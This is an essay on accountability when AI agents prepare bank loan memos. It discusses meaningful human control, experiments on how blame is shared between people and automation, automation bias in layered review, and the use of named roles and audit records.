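Mills says that responsible people may lose "meaningful human control", a phrase that comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

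Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. The bank's reason in this case is to avoid lending to companies with debt above 4.0 times EBITDA. The pipeline responded to a reported ratio of 3.0 when the true ratio was 4.5, so it failed at tracking. A good automated gate with access to the accounts could have fixed that without anyone at the checkpoint, and so could the analyst if she had read the note. The officer could not have fixed it by signing, because she had the same false figure as the agents.

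Tracing is harder to satisfy because it requires one person to both understand how the agent fails and accept responsibility for the loan. The analyst sees the agent's tables every day and may know exactly how it fails, but she thinks of the loan as the officer's. The officer accepts that the loan is hers but may know nothing about how the agent fails. The bank could give her that knowledge by showing her how many debts the agent and the analysts miss in tests, or by having her check the debt figure herself on the largest loans.

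Both conditions can be met to varying degrees, and the theory sets no minimum for either. Mills also uses the phrase without defining a test for it. A manager who wanted to show that staff had meaningful control would have to choose a measure, such as the share of planted errors they catch.

### Experiments on blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues tested part of Elish's claim in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about a pedestrian killed by a car that a person and a machine controlled together, and said whom they blamed. When only one of the two had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both had, they blamed the machine less. Both also made mistakes in the packaging loan, where the agent dropped the debt and the analyst missed the omission.

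In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to imagine a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |
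| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Participants in the experiment did not judge the radiologist significantly less harshly when the AI had made the same mistake, and they judged her much more harshly when it had been right. If people judge bankers the same way, a clean result from the checking agent would do little to protect the credit officer, while a warning she had overruled would count heavily against her. She would then have a reason to send back every flagged memo, including the sound ones. But participants judged only the radiologist, so the experiment can't show whether she drew blame away from the hospital or the software company.

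An older experiment, Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), is closer to that question, although it involved no machines. One player could divide some money fairly or unfairly, or leave the choice to another player. When the second player chose the unfair division, the people who lost out mainly punished that player rather than the one who had delegated. A bank that leaves the last decision to an officer might escape some blame in the same way. However, unlike the second player, the officer did not know exactly what he was choosing.

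All three experiments measure the reactions of people who know only a few facts. A supervisor who can read the bank's emails and logs may divide the blame differently.

### When another checkpoint weakens accountability

Adding checkpoints puts more names on the file but may not make a bank more accountable. British banks had many people with control duties before the 2008 crisis. In 2013, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines of defence had given false comfort, that responsibilities had been blurred and accountability diluted, and that senior bankers had hidden behind collective decisions. The Commission was examining failures, so it said little about banks where the same system worked.

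A reviewer has less reason to be careful when someone else will check after her. Suppose careful reading raises the share of errors an analyst catches from 50 to 80 per cent. If she is the only reviewer, her extra effort catches 30 more of every 100 errors. If an officer then catches half of what she misses, the same effort adds only 15 to the total caught. The officer can reason the same way about the analyst.

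Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch found a loss of this kind in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023). They asked 42 people to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half worked on boards that a robot had already inspected. The robot missed five defects. People working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups searched almost all of each board and reported making a real effort, so the people working after the robot may have looked without paying full attention.

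Adding a second reviewer may not help either. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better than Individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) describes a flight simulation in which crews of two were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation had not reported.

Banks may still add checkpoints for reasons unrelated to errors. Freshfields highlights the Mills Review's warning that a firm will probably demand human confirmation at every step if it can't establish who pays for a loss caused by another party's agent. Those confirmations would help settle liability, but the people giving them may have nothing to check.

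A reviewer who approves every step and also gives the final sign-off is judging her own work, as the expert who directed the Discover crews may have been. Suppose the credit officer reads an early draft and tells the narrative agent to say less about the manufacturer's dependence on one customer. The finished memo's calm tone will seem right to her because she asked for it. Under maker-checker, she has become a maker, so someone else should approve the loan.

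The analyst who changes a debt figure is also a maker, but her correction is easier to check because she can cite the source page and a colleague can confirm the number in a minute. A decision about emphasis can't be checked this way, so a bank should be stricter about separating the people who direct an agent's judgment from those who approve the result.

### Named roles and separate records

Defenders of multiple checkpoints can reply that responsibility disappears because of vague duties rather than shared work. On this view, the analyst should answer for whether the table includes every debt, and the officer for the decision to lend. The pipeline's owner should answer for the agents' error rates, and the head of lending for whether the checks are good enough. No one could then excuse a failure in their own duty by pointing to someone else's signature.

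Separate records would support those duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) defines a chain of records that runs from the source data to the final action, with an entry for each handoff between agents. For the packaging loan, this chain could show that the extraction agent dropped the $12 million, that the analyst released the table after four minutes, and that the officer never opened the accounts. If the bank kept only a final signature, it would have to reconstruct all of this from memory.

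The best evidence for the reply comes from another flight simulation, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and those participants showed less automation bias than the others. What people answer for therefore matters, and an analyst who has to explain missed debts will probably read more carefully than one who has to explain a backlog.

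Evidence from banks is weaker. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the Senior Managers Regime in 2020, about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their supervisor this, and the survey did not count mistakes. The TSB case shows that regulators can penalise the person in a named role, but the fine came five years after the failure.

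Records of errors may improve. The FCA has said that firms' incident reporting must cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). If an analyst finds a missing $12 million before the officer sees the memo, that is presumably a near miss, and the firm would credit the reviewer by name in its report.

Naming who is responsible can also create the moral crumple zones it is supposed to prevent. A bank could make the analyst answerable for every debt in the table but give her only three minutes to check the table. She can fairly be held responsible only if she has the accounts, time to read the notes, and the authority to hold the table until someone answers her questions. The head of lending controls all three, so his entry in the record should state what he gave her.
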